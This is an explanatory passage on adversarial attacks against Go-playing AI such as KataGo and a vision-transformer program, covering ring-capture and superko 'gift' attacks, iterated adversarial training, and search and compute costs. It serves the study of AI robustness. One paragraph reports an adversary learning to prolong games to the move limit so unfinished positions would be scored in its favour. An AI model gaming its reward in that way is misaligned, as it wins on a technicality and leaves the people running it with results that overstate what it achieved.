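Wang and colleagues looked for the mistake inside the 2022 KataGo network. Each main layer produces 256 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. The researchers ran the network without search on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and one without, and compared the activations.

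The test used three pairs of positions, each with one position containing a ring-shaped group and another in which the ring was broken. One pair was based on a simple position built by hand, another on a real game, and the third on one of the adversary's games. Swapping the colours of one or two stones, or moving a single stone by one point, was enough to break the ring. These changes barely affected the score and didn't alter which groups were alive or the best next move. For the first two pairs, however, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

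At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board between the closed and the broken ring. Two further comparisons linked the same channels to closed rings:

- **Before and after training on rings.** The researchers ran the 2022 network and a later version that had trained on ring positions on the same closed ring. Training had changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did.
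- **A ring that was already broken.** Moving a stone in a position without a closed ring had no unusual effect on these channels, so they don't simply react to any small change.

When the closed ring was safe from capture anyway, the difference was still visible but fainter.

These channels, at layer 26, clearly respond to closed rings, but Wang and colleagues caution that they may not be the root cause of the error, because the later version's activations start to differ from the 2022 network's after about layer 11. The difference becomes pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues could have tested the channels' role more directly by altering them to see whether KataGo would then judge the ring correctly, but they didn't, and they had only a few positions.

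The activations also don't show that KataGo is counting liberties. If Wu's explanation is right, the error should build up over many layers, because messages need many layers to go round the ring. But a network that used board-wide information to mistake the ring for a living group could produce the same pattern. Haoxing Du, who had studied the inner workings of Leela Zero, told the forum that it was probably not that hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works, but that a group of researchers who had looked into a related liberty-counting problem hadn't got very far.

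### Larger convolutions

Wang's team also tried convolutions with larger kernels. The kernel is the patch of the board that a convolution reads at once, so a larger one carries information further in each layer, but the networks were no better at judging rings.

This trial was inconclusive, as a member of the team acknowledged. Larger kernels reduce a network's need to work locally, but training may still lead it to do so. The researchers also trained these networks on old KataGo self-play games rather than on games the networks generated themselves. Those games contained very few large rings, and KataGo, which misjudges such rings, had played both sides. Even a network well suited to judging rings would have had little chance to learn how from these games.

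### A program built on a vision transformer

To test the role of convolutions, Tseng and colleagues replaced them with a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. It divides the board into patches of two by two points and uses attention, which lets every patch use information from every other patch within a single layer. Information about a liberty therefore doesn't have to pass from stone to stone. Before the experiment, Wu had written that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

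Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's input features and output layers and used a similar self-play method. They trained transformers with 4, 8 and finally 16 layers, training each larger network first on games played by the smaller ones. All the games came from transformers, so the program couldn't learn the weakness by imitating a convolutional network. Training took 563 V100 GPU-days, less than 3% of their estimate for the 2022 KataGo network.

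The program was still strong enough for a meaningful test. Tseng and colleagues estimated its rating from games against several KataGo networks. Their estimate was 3,863 with 32,768 visits per move, 14 points below the highest rating any human had reached at the time, and 3,974 with 65,536 visits. The program also reached ninth place on the KGS server, ahead of several KataGo bots.

According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, the program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, then lost one game and won one against Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional. Three games are too few to show how strong the program is, especially since the two against Li were fast games with five minutes each plus overtime.

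Li won his game by playing the flying dagger, which the program handled badly. Tseng and colleagues hadn't trained it on the extra positions that had fixed the same weakness in KataGo. So at least one weakness in Go programs recurs under similar training even when the network is different.

### The transformer falls for rings too

The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program at 512 visits. That is close to its win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and far more than a novice-level player could expect to win by ordinary play.

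Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the transformer for 409 GPU-days. It trained only against searches of up to 2,048 visits per move, but it won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The boards in its games are crowded, with the ring in the centre and a small group inside it.

In one game described in *Vision transformer*, the program closed its ring on move 248 and captured the group inside it seven moves later. Such a capture is the normal way to save a ring, but the adversary played back into the empty space and built another group there. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the adversary captured it on move 335.

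In the comments on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, a reader wondered whether the newer attacks worked mainly by delaying the loss until it was too many moves ahead for the network to detect. KataGo's developer replied that the attack on the transformer still targeted a cyclic group. The delay probably helps the attacks against search, but it doesn't explain why the network misjudges rings in particular.

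As a control, Tseng and colleagues trained a 10-block convolutional network with similar settings, and it was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer. The adversary retrained against the transformer also beat the convolutional network easily, so that attack doesn't depend on a peculiarity of transformers.

Both the convolutional program and the transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger during training. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer. This suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength, but the advantage disappeared with training.

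### What the transformer test rules out

A program without convolutional layers in its main network has the same weakness, so the weakness can't depend on convolutions alone. The project's website makes the stronger claim that this test rules out convolutions as the root cause. That would follow if all these programs fail for the same reason, which seems likely but isn't certain. KataGo could still make the mistake because of its convolutions, and a transformer for some other reason.

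A version of Wu's counting explanation could apply to both convolutional networks and transformers. Attention lets a transformer use information from the whole board at once, but it may not count liberties that way. It could learn to pass totals between neighbouring patches if this works in nearly every training game. Nobody has examined the transformer's activations to see whether it does.

The transformer did little better on smaller boards, where rings are shorter. The retrained adversary beat it on boards as small as 13 by 13, and the original adversary had needed at least 12 by 12 against KataGo. This is evidence against the objection that 16 layers may be too few to analyse a large ring, since the transformer should then have coped better on small boards.

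Tseng and colleagues also built a position by hand with a small closed ring on an 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the transformer program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's estimated chance fell to 1.7%, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the program judged the closed ring correctly, giving White only 6.5%. More search can therefore correct the mistake in a simple position, but the network makes it even when the ring is small.

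These results make it unlikely that a few more layers would solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would. They conclude that the shared weakness comes either from AlphaZero-style training or from deep learning more generally, and consider self-play the more likely cause. Their experiment isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because they changed the network but kept the training method. To do that, someone would also have to train a strong program without ordinary self-play and attack it in the same way.

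### Mixing convolutions with attention

A network can also use both methods. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined them in ResTNet, which they describe in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. This Wu is not KataGo's creator. The paper's original title presented ResTNet as a defence against attacks like the cyclic one. The newest version, from July 2025, puts more emphasis on general playing strength.

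ResTNet alternates convolutional blocks, which pick up local patterns, with transformer blocks, which connect distant parts of the board. The team first compared mixtures of the two on a 9-by-9 board by playing them against four KataGo networks. A network with only transformer blocks won about 40% of its games, one with only convolutional blocks won about 55%, and the best mixture won about 61%. Tseng and colleagues also found that their transformer was weaker than a convolutional network that used the same amount of computation, although KataGo added transformer networks in 2026.

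For the full-size board, Ju and colleagues compared a network of 10 convolutional blocks with one of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human players, because training by self-play would have cost too much. Each network then took over from a position in each of 24 games that the original cyclic adversary had played against KataGo, at a point where a ring was already on the board. Each position was played 30 times, for 720 games per network.

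| Measure | Convolutions only | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the cyclic adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Error in judging who owns the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The error is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the true owner, where 1 stands for Black and −1 for White. Always predicting 0, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1, and always predicting the wrong owner with full certainty would give 4. ResTNet's 1.07 is a large improvement, but it is no better than always predicting 0. Since ResTNet judged some rings correctly, it must have been badly wrong about others.

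The fall in losses is too large to be chance if the 24 positions are typical. The paper's margins of error, about three percentage points, treat all 720 games as independent, but each position appears 30 times, so the uncertainty about how ResTNet would do in new ring positions is larger. The games also start with a ring already on the board, so they don't test the earlier part of the attack, in which the adversary gets its opponent to build one.

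Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against ResTNet, so ResTNet's 23.91% shows only how well it resists an attacker trained against KataGo. The transformer program had also resisted the original adversary well, but it lost most of its games to the retrained one. Mixing in attention does seem to help a network judge rings, so the type of network probably matters to some extent.

Self-play doesn't seem to be necessary for the weakness either. The purely convolutional network in this comparison learned from human games and never played against itself, yet it misjudged the rings badly and lost most of its games from those positions. It was much weaker than KataGo, so some of the losses may have been ordinary mistakes, but its errors about who owned the rings are the same kind of failure. Large rings that are open to capture are very rare in both strong human play and self-play, so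 neither gives a network many examples to learn from.

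## Does training against the attack remove the weakness?

If Go programs misjudge rings because rings are rare in their training games, training on more rings should help. KataGo's developers have done this since December 2022, and the retrained networks soon learned to beat the original cyclic adversary. But researchers then trained new attackers that beat those networks too, mostly by capturing other kinds of ring.

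An adaptive attack is one trained again after a defence is in place. It is a fairer test than replaying the old attack, because a real opponent whose method stops working will look for another.

### Training games that start with a ring

KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from positions that its developers chose because they rarely come up otherwise, according to Tseng and colleagues. In December 2022, the developers added ring positions that they wrote by hand, based on the original cyclic adversary's strategy. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions. Online players kept finding other kinds of ring, and as the developers added those, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

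KataGo plays both sides from a starting position that already contains the ring, so neither copy has to build one. When the capture is only a few moves away, the search can find it and the network can learn from it.

Progress was uneven. In early 2023, Wu posted test positions in the Online Go Server thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, with graphs of how successive networks evaluated them. In one group of positions, the ring was safe and KataGo's estimated chance of winning should have been above 90%, but the estimates varied widely. Many had dipped partway through the training because the network "over-learned" that rings die. Wu found that the value head learned more slowly than the policy head. Another user wrote that KataGo now needed about 5,000 visits to correct some positions that had previously taken millions, but was still partly blind to rings with many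 liberties left.

By May 2023, the defence worked well against the original attacker. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that the network released that month, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against the original cyclic adversary. The 2022 network had lost every such game.

### A new attacker for each new network

Wang and colleagues then continued training the original cyclic adversary, this time against the May 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks. The table shows how often each new attacker won when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

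| KataGo network | New attacker's win rate | How its rings differed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 47% | Moved from the corner to the middle of one side |
| December 2023 | 65% | Built around nearly the same inside shape in every game |
| May 2024 | 75% | Larger and oblong |

The attacker that beat the December 2023 network is called the continuous adversary because the researchers kept switching its victim to the newest KataGo network over several months. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game in which the adversary had outlined a group in the centre by move 65 and KataGo had loosely surrounded it by move 98. KataGo could still have escaped at move 210, but the adversary captured the surrounding stones at move 217. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer ways to attack it, so the adversary had to rely on one narrow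 pattern.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attacker's games to KataGo's training. The attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network, a faster drop than when KataGo first trained on rings. The researchers then trained the attacker that uses larger rings, known as the big adversary. They started from the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained for 293 V100 GPU-days. The big adversary's win rate was still rising when they stopped.

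The big adversary also beat earlier KataGo networks of the same design. This suggests that KataGo had always misjudged these larger rings, and that the training on other rings neither caused nor fixed the problem.

The three attackers had different amounts of training and different settings, so their rising win rates don't show that KataGo became easier to beat. But compared with the May 2023 network, the December 2023 network had trained on rings for over three times as many examples, and the May 2024 network for almost five times as many. If more of the same training were removing the weakness, the later attackers should have found it much harder to win.

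### A different weakness: the gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in KataGo that didn't involve rings. They took an early version of the original cyclic adversary, from before it learned to attack rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 visits per move, a setting they estimate to be well above human level, but it did much worse against longer searches.

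During training, the adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, when the training program scored the unfinished position. The researchers worried that it would learn to win on positions it would have lost if play had continued. They first counted games that reached the limit as losses, which cut the share of such games from 59% to 22%. They then penalized them more heavily than ordinary losses, which ended the stalling.

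The attack it eventually found depends on superko, the rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position. The invented position below shows the bottom left corner of a larger board. KataGo is White, and its outer stones are safe.

```
    a  b  c  d
6   W  W  W  .
5   B  B  W  .
4   .  B  W  .
3   .  B  W  .
2   B  B  W  W
1   .  W  .  W
```

Black's group is dead. It has one eye, the two empty points at a3 and a4, and it can't make another. If Black plays a1, White connects at c1. White could leave the corner alone or play c1 to be safe, but in the gift attack it does neither:

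1. White plays a1. This is the gift, because the stones at a1 and b1 now have only one liberty, at c1.
2. Black plays c1 and captures both stones.
3. White needs to play b1, which would capture the stone at c1. But this would leave a white stone at b1 and nothing at a1 or c1, exactly as before the gift, so superko forbids it. White has to play somewhere else.
4. Black plays b1. The empty point at a1 is now a second eye, and the dead group is alive.

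Go players call this pattern "sending two, returning one". Some rule sets use a milder version of superko, which forbids repeating a position only when the same player is to move. White could then recapture at step 3, but this would only restore the original position, so the gift would still gain nothing.

White can also get around the rule by first making a threat elsewhere. If Black answers it, the board has changed and White can recapture. For this reason, Kellin Pelrine played very solidly when he copied the attack by hand, to leave KataGo with few threats.

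*Positional adversarial training* describes one of the adversary's wins in detail. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263, the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, after which any further offer there would save the adversary's dead group. KataGo offered two stones there again at move 344, and by move 347 the adversary had captured them and made its second eye. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

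### Why the network ignores the rule

Wu described the gift attack as a simple blind spot in both the policy head and the value head. He disagreed with a commenter on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the research, who thought the attack might work by delaying the loss until it was too far ahead for the network to detect. Wu's reason was that the gift goes wrong within two or three moves, which also explains why search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring.

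Wu found from the network's raw outputs that changing the superko rule did not change its predictions in these positions. He suggested two reasons. First, the choice of superko rule affects the best move in far fewer than one position in a thousand. Second, the same shape appears fairly often in ordinary games with the moves in a different order, so superko doesn't apply and the gift is harmless. The network probably learned from those games that the shape is harmless, and wrongly treats it as harmless when superko does apply.

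KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves that superko forbids. But when KataGo decides whether to make the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away, so the input probably gives no warning.

As in Wu's explanation for rings, the network learned a shortcut that works in nearly every training game. But the gift attack doesn't involve loops or information travelling across the board, so it strengthens the case that rare situations are a problem in themselves, whatever type of network the program uses.

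The attacker was highly specialised. It never won against the 2022 network or the vision-transformer program, even when they searched only four visits per move. However, older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the attacker's games when Wu tested them. They seem to have had the same weakness, but the attacker had learned to steer only the December 2023 network into such positions. Wu added gift positions to KataGo's training in February 2024, and the attacker then lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network.

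### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers had responded to each attack after someone else found it. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the process with iterated adversarial training, in which a victim and an adversary take turns to improve. They started from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until the victim's win rate stopped rising, then froze the victim and trained the adversary against it.

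The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, so that it would not forget how to play ordinary Go. Because each self-play game gives twice as many examples of move choices, self-play supplied about 90% of them:

(82 × 2) / (82 × 2 + 18) ≈ 0.90

The researchers chose this mixture after trial runs. When self-play made up 80% or less of the mixture, the victim often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and when it made up 95% or more, the victim took longer to learn to beat the adversary.

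This is a far larger share than KataGo's few tenths of a percent. It also doesn't need a Go expert to write positions, since the adversary creates them by playing. But the victim needs more games to learn the same thing, because it has to play through the opening of every game before a ring appears.

| Round | Training the victim (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | What the new adversary did |
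|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | Put a small living group inside a ring that had an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | Built a very large group inside the ring |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | Moved the ring towards the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | Took territory first, then let the victim invade and cut off the inside group |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | Same plan, with a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | Same plan |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | Built an inside group with one to three kos |
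| 8 | 32 | 308 | Usually used a single ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | Built a small diamond inside the ring |

Each victim learned to stop the previous round's attack, and with 256 visits of search it quickly won more than 95% of its games against that adversary. In the last round, the victim's win rate with only 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%, so the network itself had improved and relied less on search. But the victims rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played very badly by normal standards, and victims with almost no search kept losing.

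Every adversary attacked a ring of stones, but the victim programs had to learn to counter each attack separately. Tseng and colleagues say that the attacks would seem much the same to a human player, and that someone who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

Some of the later rounds were weak tests. From round 5 to round 8, the adversaries trained only against victims with at most 64 visits, because training against stronger ones would have taken too much compute. Three of these adversaries did poorly even against victims using modest search. The researchers think these three got stuck on a bad strategy, since the last adversary beat all nine victims. They also doubt that a victim learns much from training against such weak adversaries. Nine rounds with strong adversaries throughout might have produced a better defence.

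### Attacks on the final program

The adversary from round 9 won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits. No victim had trained against this adversary, so these games were the first test of the finished defence. But the adversary was developed from attackers the victim had already faced, and it had trained against every earlier victim.

The researchers therefore trained two more attackers that had never played against those earlier victims. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes games that both attackers played.

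The first, the atari adversary, started from the same early version as the gift attacker. It won 81% of its games against the final victim with 512 visits. It gets the victim to build a ring containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones separated by two empty points. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays one of those points, the owner plays the other. In one game, the ring had formed by move 102, and the adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding it. It then threatened to split the joints. The victim connected them at moves 218, 220 and 222, using up the ring's liberties, and the adversary captured the whole ring at move 223.

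The adversary had left many of its own stones in atari, so the victim could have saved itself by capturing some of them. An amateur would only need to notice that connecting the last joint fills the ring's last safe liberty.

The second attacker, the stalling adversary, started training from the finished original cyclic adversary. It opens the game by passing, and in one example places its first stone only at move 9. Nobody is sure why this helps. The stalling adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits. When it plays Black, the attack relies on a KataGo setting that stops the victim from passing in reply and winning immediately on White's bonus points. The researchers expect that training would have found a different attack if the setting had been off.

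Both attackers nearly always lost once the victim had 4,096 visits, so iterated training made the program harder to beat. But the adversary from round 9 shows that some attacks still work against that much search.

### What the defence cost in ordinary play

The final victim lost 66% of its games against the 2022 KataGo network when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues put the difference at 107 Elo points. The final victim's estimated rating of about 5,017 is still far above any human's, but it plays worse than the network it started from, despite further training.

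The researchers had expected some loss because they cared more about robustness than KataGo's developers did. Part of the loss may also have come from switching off several features of KataGo's self-play, such as handicap games and the mixture of quick and full searches, to simplify training.

A perfect Go player would be both as strong and as robust as possible, so the game itself doesn't require this trade-off. In some image-recognition tasks, by contrast, making a classifier more robust may necessarily make it less accurate on ordinary pictures. The trade-off exists in Go only because a network's limited capacity and training have to be split between strength and robustness. KataGo's own networks kept getting stronger while training on a much smaller share of ring positions, but they remained vulnerable to new attacks at 4,096 visits.

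### Does the list of ring fights ever end?

When the cyclic attack was new, a contributor to the Online Go Server thread hoped that the weaknesses could be fixed one at a time. Image classifiers trained on one set of attacks remain vulnerable to slightly different ones that look like noise, but the attacks on KataGo fell into clear categories, such as early passing and rings. The contributor thought that once the network was roughly accurate on each category, search would correct the remaining errors, and eventually no obvious weaknesses would remain.

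Wu later explained why attackers might be able to keep finding new attacks indefinitely within one category. Ring fights vary in many ways that affect the right move. The ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. Its stones may be solidly or loosely connected. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both. These four features give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 combinations. If three groups are involved and each has between one and ten liberties, there are 54,000, before counting kos or ring size.

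Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn general lessons. According to Wu, too little of that knowledge carries over to rings. An attacker needs to find only one kind of ring that the network misjudges, and it then gains little by looking for others. Each new attacker therefore shows developers only a tiny part of the problem.

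People need far fewer examples to learn. Wu pointed out in the thread that a person who loses a game can work out where it went wrong, try other moves and ask why they would have worked, while KataGo's training uses only the moves and the result. But he noticed that the estimates for many of his test positions rose and fell together during training, which suggested that the network was learning a few general ideas about rings as well as individual cases.

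The iterated experiment partly supports this more hopeful observation. The continuous adversary, which had trained only against KataGo's own networks, won just 5% of its games against the final victim, which had never played it. The victims had improved steadily against this adversary over the first four rounds, then levelled off. So training on some ring attacks protects against others, but not all. Attacks can also transfer to new networks, as the adversary from round 9 won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never played.

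Each victim also beat all the earlier adversaries when it had at least 16 visits, probably because the researchers had kept the games from every previous round in the training data, mostly by accident. This counts against a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that compared retraining to squeezing a balloon, because fixing the weakness in one place might push it into another. If that were right, an attack from an early round should have started to work again later. The new attacks succeeded because the victims hadn't yet been trained against them.

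Tseng and colleagues are somewhat encouraged by how little compute the victims needed to learn to stop a known attack. Over nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282, about one eighteenth as much. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because about 420 of the adversaries' GPU-days in round 4 went to a training schedule that the researchers later thought unnecessary. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might produce a program with no exploitable weakness left.

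This depends on how many attacks the collection would need, which nobody knows. A few hundred might be enough if each lesson carries over to many other ring fights. If Wu is right that little carries over, even thousands could leave plenty for the next attacker to find. Although each fix takes few resources, the defender still has to learn about every kind of ring an attacker could create, because an attacker needs only one that works.

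### Making attacks cheaper to find

Most of the computation in iterated training went into finding attacks, so Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster methods. One is latent adversarial training, which *Beyond the Board* also recommends. It disturbs the network's internal activations directly and trains the network to give the right output anyway, so there is no need to find a series of moves that would produce the same disturbance. The difficulty in Go would be choosing disturbances that resemble the network's mistakes about real positions.

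*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, a method that searches for varied situations in which a fixed program does badly, without training an attacker. The paper contrasts MADRID's speed with the computationally intensive training and tree search behind the attack on KataGo. Variety would be useful here because a trained adversary usually settles on a single kind of ring. In Go, such a search might produce starting positions like the ones KataGo's developers wrote by hand. It would not show whether an opponent could bring about those positions in a real game, but a developer who only wanted more training material wouldn't need to know that.

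### Training against a population

Another proposal is to replace ordinary self-play with a method that keeps a population of different players, such as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO works out the best mixture of its current players, trains a new player to beat that mixture, adds that player to the population and repeats.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the population starts with a player that always picks rock. The best reply is paper, so PSRO adds a player that always picks paper. The best mixture of these two is to play paper every time, and the best reply to that is scissors, so PSRO adds a player that always picks scissors. The best mixture of all three is a third of each, which no opponent can exploit. PSRO avoids the cycling of ordinary self-play because it keeps the old players.

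In principle, this could discover something like the cyclic attack during training and remove the weakness before release. In Go, however, each useful new player might take as much compute to train as one of the adversaries above. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on a variant of George Brown's idealised self-play, describes two common problems. Developers have to cut each new player's training short to stay within budget, which fills the population with half-trained players, and each added player helps less as the population grows. The weak adversaries in the middle rounds of the iterated experiment show how such problems could arise in Go.

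Results from other games are mixed. Tseng and colleagues mention DeepNash, which approximates unexploitable play in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go. But in the Street Fighter tests in *Reinforcement Learning*, a newly trained attacker eventually beat players trained with every method, including PSRO. The PSRO player's exploitability was 0.97 on the left side and 0.88 on the right, compared with 0.96 and 0.91 for a simpler method in which the two sides learn independently. Most methods improved on a player trained without a learning opponent, but none came close to being unexploitable.

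### Programs that learn while they play

All the attacks so far rely on the victim staying the same. An adversary can lose thousands of games while it learns to surround KataGo's stones, and KataGo does not adapt. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while attackers are still probing it. A Go server could, for example, add each suspicious loss to the next day's training. This would not protect against an attacker who practises on a private copy and uses the finished method only once, which is possible because KataGo's weights are free to download.

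KataGo's release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe a very limited form of memory, an experimental cache added in October 2025. When a user explores a line of play and the search finds a good move that the network had missed, the program stores it. If the user then steps back to an earlier position, the search is much more likely to find the same move. The developers built the cache for people analysing games, left it off by default and did not present it as a defence. It helps only after the search has found the network's mistake, which in a game against a cyclic adversary often happens too late.

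The latest KataGo network targeted by a published attack is the May 2024 network. KataGo has since introduced new transformer networks, and *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, says they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. No one appears to have published an attack trained against these networks.

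## Do longer search and stronger networks make a Go program harder to exploit?

Instead of training KataGo on rings, its developers could try to make it a better player in general by letting it search longer or training a stronger network. Longer search helps against every known attack, but it helps much less against the best ring attacks than against an ordinary opponent. The effect of stronger networks is harder to judge, because KataGo's networks changed in several other ways as they improved.

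### How much longer search helps

The original cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against the 2022 KataGo network when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues report that the adversary, using only 600 visits per move, won 82% when KataGo used a million and 72% when it used ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

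The Elo formula gives a way to compare such changes across programs. A win rate of 97.3% implies a lead of 623 points, and 72% implies 164. Multiplying its search by about 2,400, or doubling it 11.25 times, therefore gained KataGo 459 points against this opponent:

459 / 11.25 ≈ 41 points per doubling

The table shows the same calculation for the defended programs. The win rates in the first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest come from Tseng and colleagues.

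| Program | Attacker | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search | Program's Elo gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo network | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 41 |
| May 2023 network | Retrained cyclic | 47% at 4,096 | 17.5% at 100,000 | 54 |
| December 2023 network | Continuous | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| May 2024 network | Big | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
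| Final victim of iterated training | Round 9 | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| Final victim of iterated training | Atari | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 |
| Final victim of iterated training | Stalling | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | 304 |

Against ordinary opponents, doubling a program's search usually adds more than 100 Elo points. The early KataGo network that gained 830 points from fifty times as many visits gained about 147 per doubling. According to KataGo's training site, doubling the program's speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 points. The vision-transformer program still gained 111 points when it went from 32,768 visits to 65,536, yet the attacker trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

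Extra search helps less as the budget grows, so these figures are only a rough guide to play at ten million visits. Tseng and colleagues made a more direct comparison by playing each defended program against a copy of itself whose search budget was fixed. The programs needed more extra search to beat their strongest attackers than to beat their own copies. They recovered fairly quickly against the atari and gift adversaries.

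Wang and colleagues report that ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. At that speed, 4,096 visits take about a second and a half, and 65,536 take about 24 seconds. With ten million visits per move, a 270-move game would take KataGo more than five days of computing, and it would still lose most such games. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search when it played professionals. If KataGo kept gaining 41 points per doubling, it would need about eleven years per move to cut the adversary's win rate to 5%. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far, but search alone is not a practical defence against this attack.

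### Why some traps survive a longer search

A search avoids a trap if it follows the losing line far enough for the network to evaluate the position as lost. Suppose, as an illustration, that KataGo's policy head gives each move in that line a probability of 10%, and the search divides its visits in the same proportions. A loss three moves ahead then gets one visit in a thousand, and a loss six moves ahead gets one in a million. A real search reallocates its visits as it evaluates more positions, but each extra move still makes the trap much harder to find.

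In the gift attack, the loss always comes within two or three moves, and the attacker's win rate drops sharply once the December 2023 network searches with more than 1,024 visits. In a ring attack, the decisive mistake can come many more moves before the capture, with an average of about six for the original cyclic adversary.

Extra visits may not correct KataGo's evaluation until the search reaches the capture. The positions before the capture still contain the ring, so the value head's estimates are all wrong in a similar way, and averaging thousands of them doesn't remove the error.

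Some ring attacks have a shorter final sequence. The atari adversary captures the ring one move after KataGo's mistake, which may be why its attack almost never works when KataGo searches with 4,096 visits.

The gift, atari and stalling adversaries used 600 visits per move and their victims used 512, so the adversaries might have been winning because they searched more. Tseng and colleagues checked this by reducing the adversaries' search and leaving the victims' unchanged. With 64 visits, the adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of their games. Without any search, they won between 13% and 29%.

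It is hard to predict which attacks will work against longer searches. No attacker trained against the defended KataGo programs faced more than about a thousand visits in training, but the continuous, big and round-9 adversaries won many games at 65,536 visits. All three started from attackers that could already beat a program with a long search, whereas the gift and atari adversaries started from an early version that couldn't. The stalling adversary also started from such an attacker, the finished original cyclic adversary, but its attack fails at 4,096 visits.

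A failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked against long searches. The atari adversary's progress had stalled when the researchers stopped training it, and they couldn't tell whether a similar jump would have followed.

### What an attack costs

Tseng and colleagues also compared the computation used to train each attacker with that used to train its victim. An attacker's total includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from. The last column counts only the new training.

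| Program | Attacker | Program's GPU-days | Attacker's GPU-days | Attacker's share | New training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 KataGo network | Original cyclic | 21,681 | 2,223 | 10% | 2,223 |
| May 2023 network | Retrained cyclic | 25,888 | 3,378 | 13% | 1,155 |
| December 2023 network | Gift | 33,482 | 1,865 | 6% | About 1,700 |
| December 2023 network | Continuous | 33,482 | 4,476 | 13% | 1,098 |
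| May 2024 network | Big | 41,511 | 3,671 | 9% | 293 |
| Final victim of iterated training | Round 9 | 28,296 | 7,337 | 26% | 1,005 |
| Final victim of iterated training | Atari | 28,296 | 1,401 | 5% | 1,237 |
| Final victim of iterated training | Stalling | 28,296 | 2,434 | 9% | 211 |

The share was 10% before the defences and between 5% and 26% afterwards. These figures alone may understate what the defences achieved, because the attacks don't all work against the same amount of search. The atari adversary's 5% produced an attack that works at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096, while the original adversary's 10% produced one that works even at ten million.

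The shares also fall as KataGo continues its ordinary training, even if an attack takes the same amount of compute. If the original attack had worked on the May 2024 network with the same 2,223 GPU-days, its share would have been only 5%. Conversely, the attacker of the vision-transformer program used 467% as much compute as the program's own training, mainly because that training took only 563 GPU-days.

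Another problem with the 26% figure is that the totals for the final victim and the round 9 adversary both include the same 6,332 GPU-days. These were spent on the original cyclic adversary and the adversaries from the first eight rounds. The victim needed those adversaries for its training, and the round 9 adversary developed from them. The round 9 adversary's new training alone comes to less than 4% of the victim's total.

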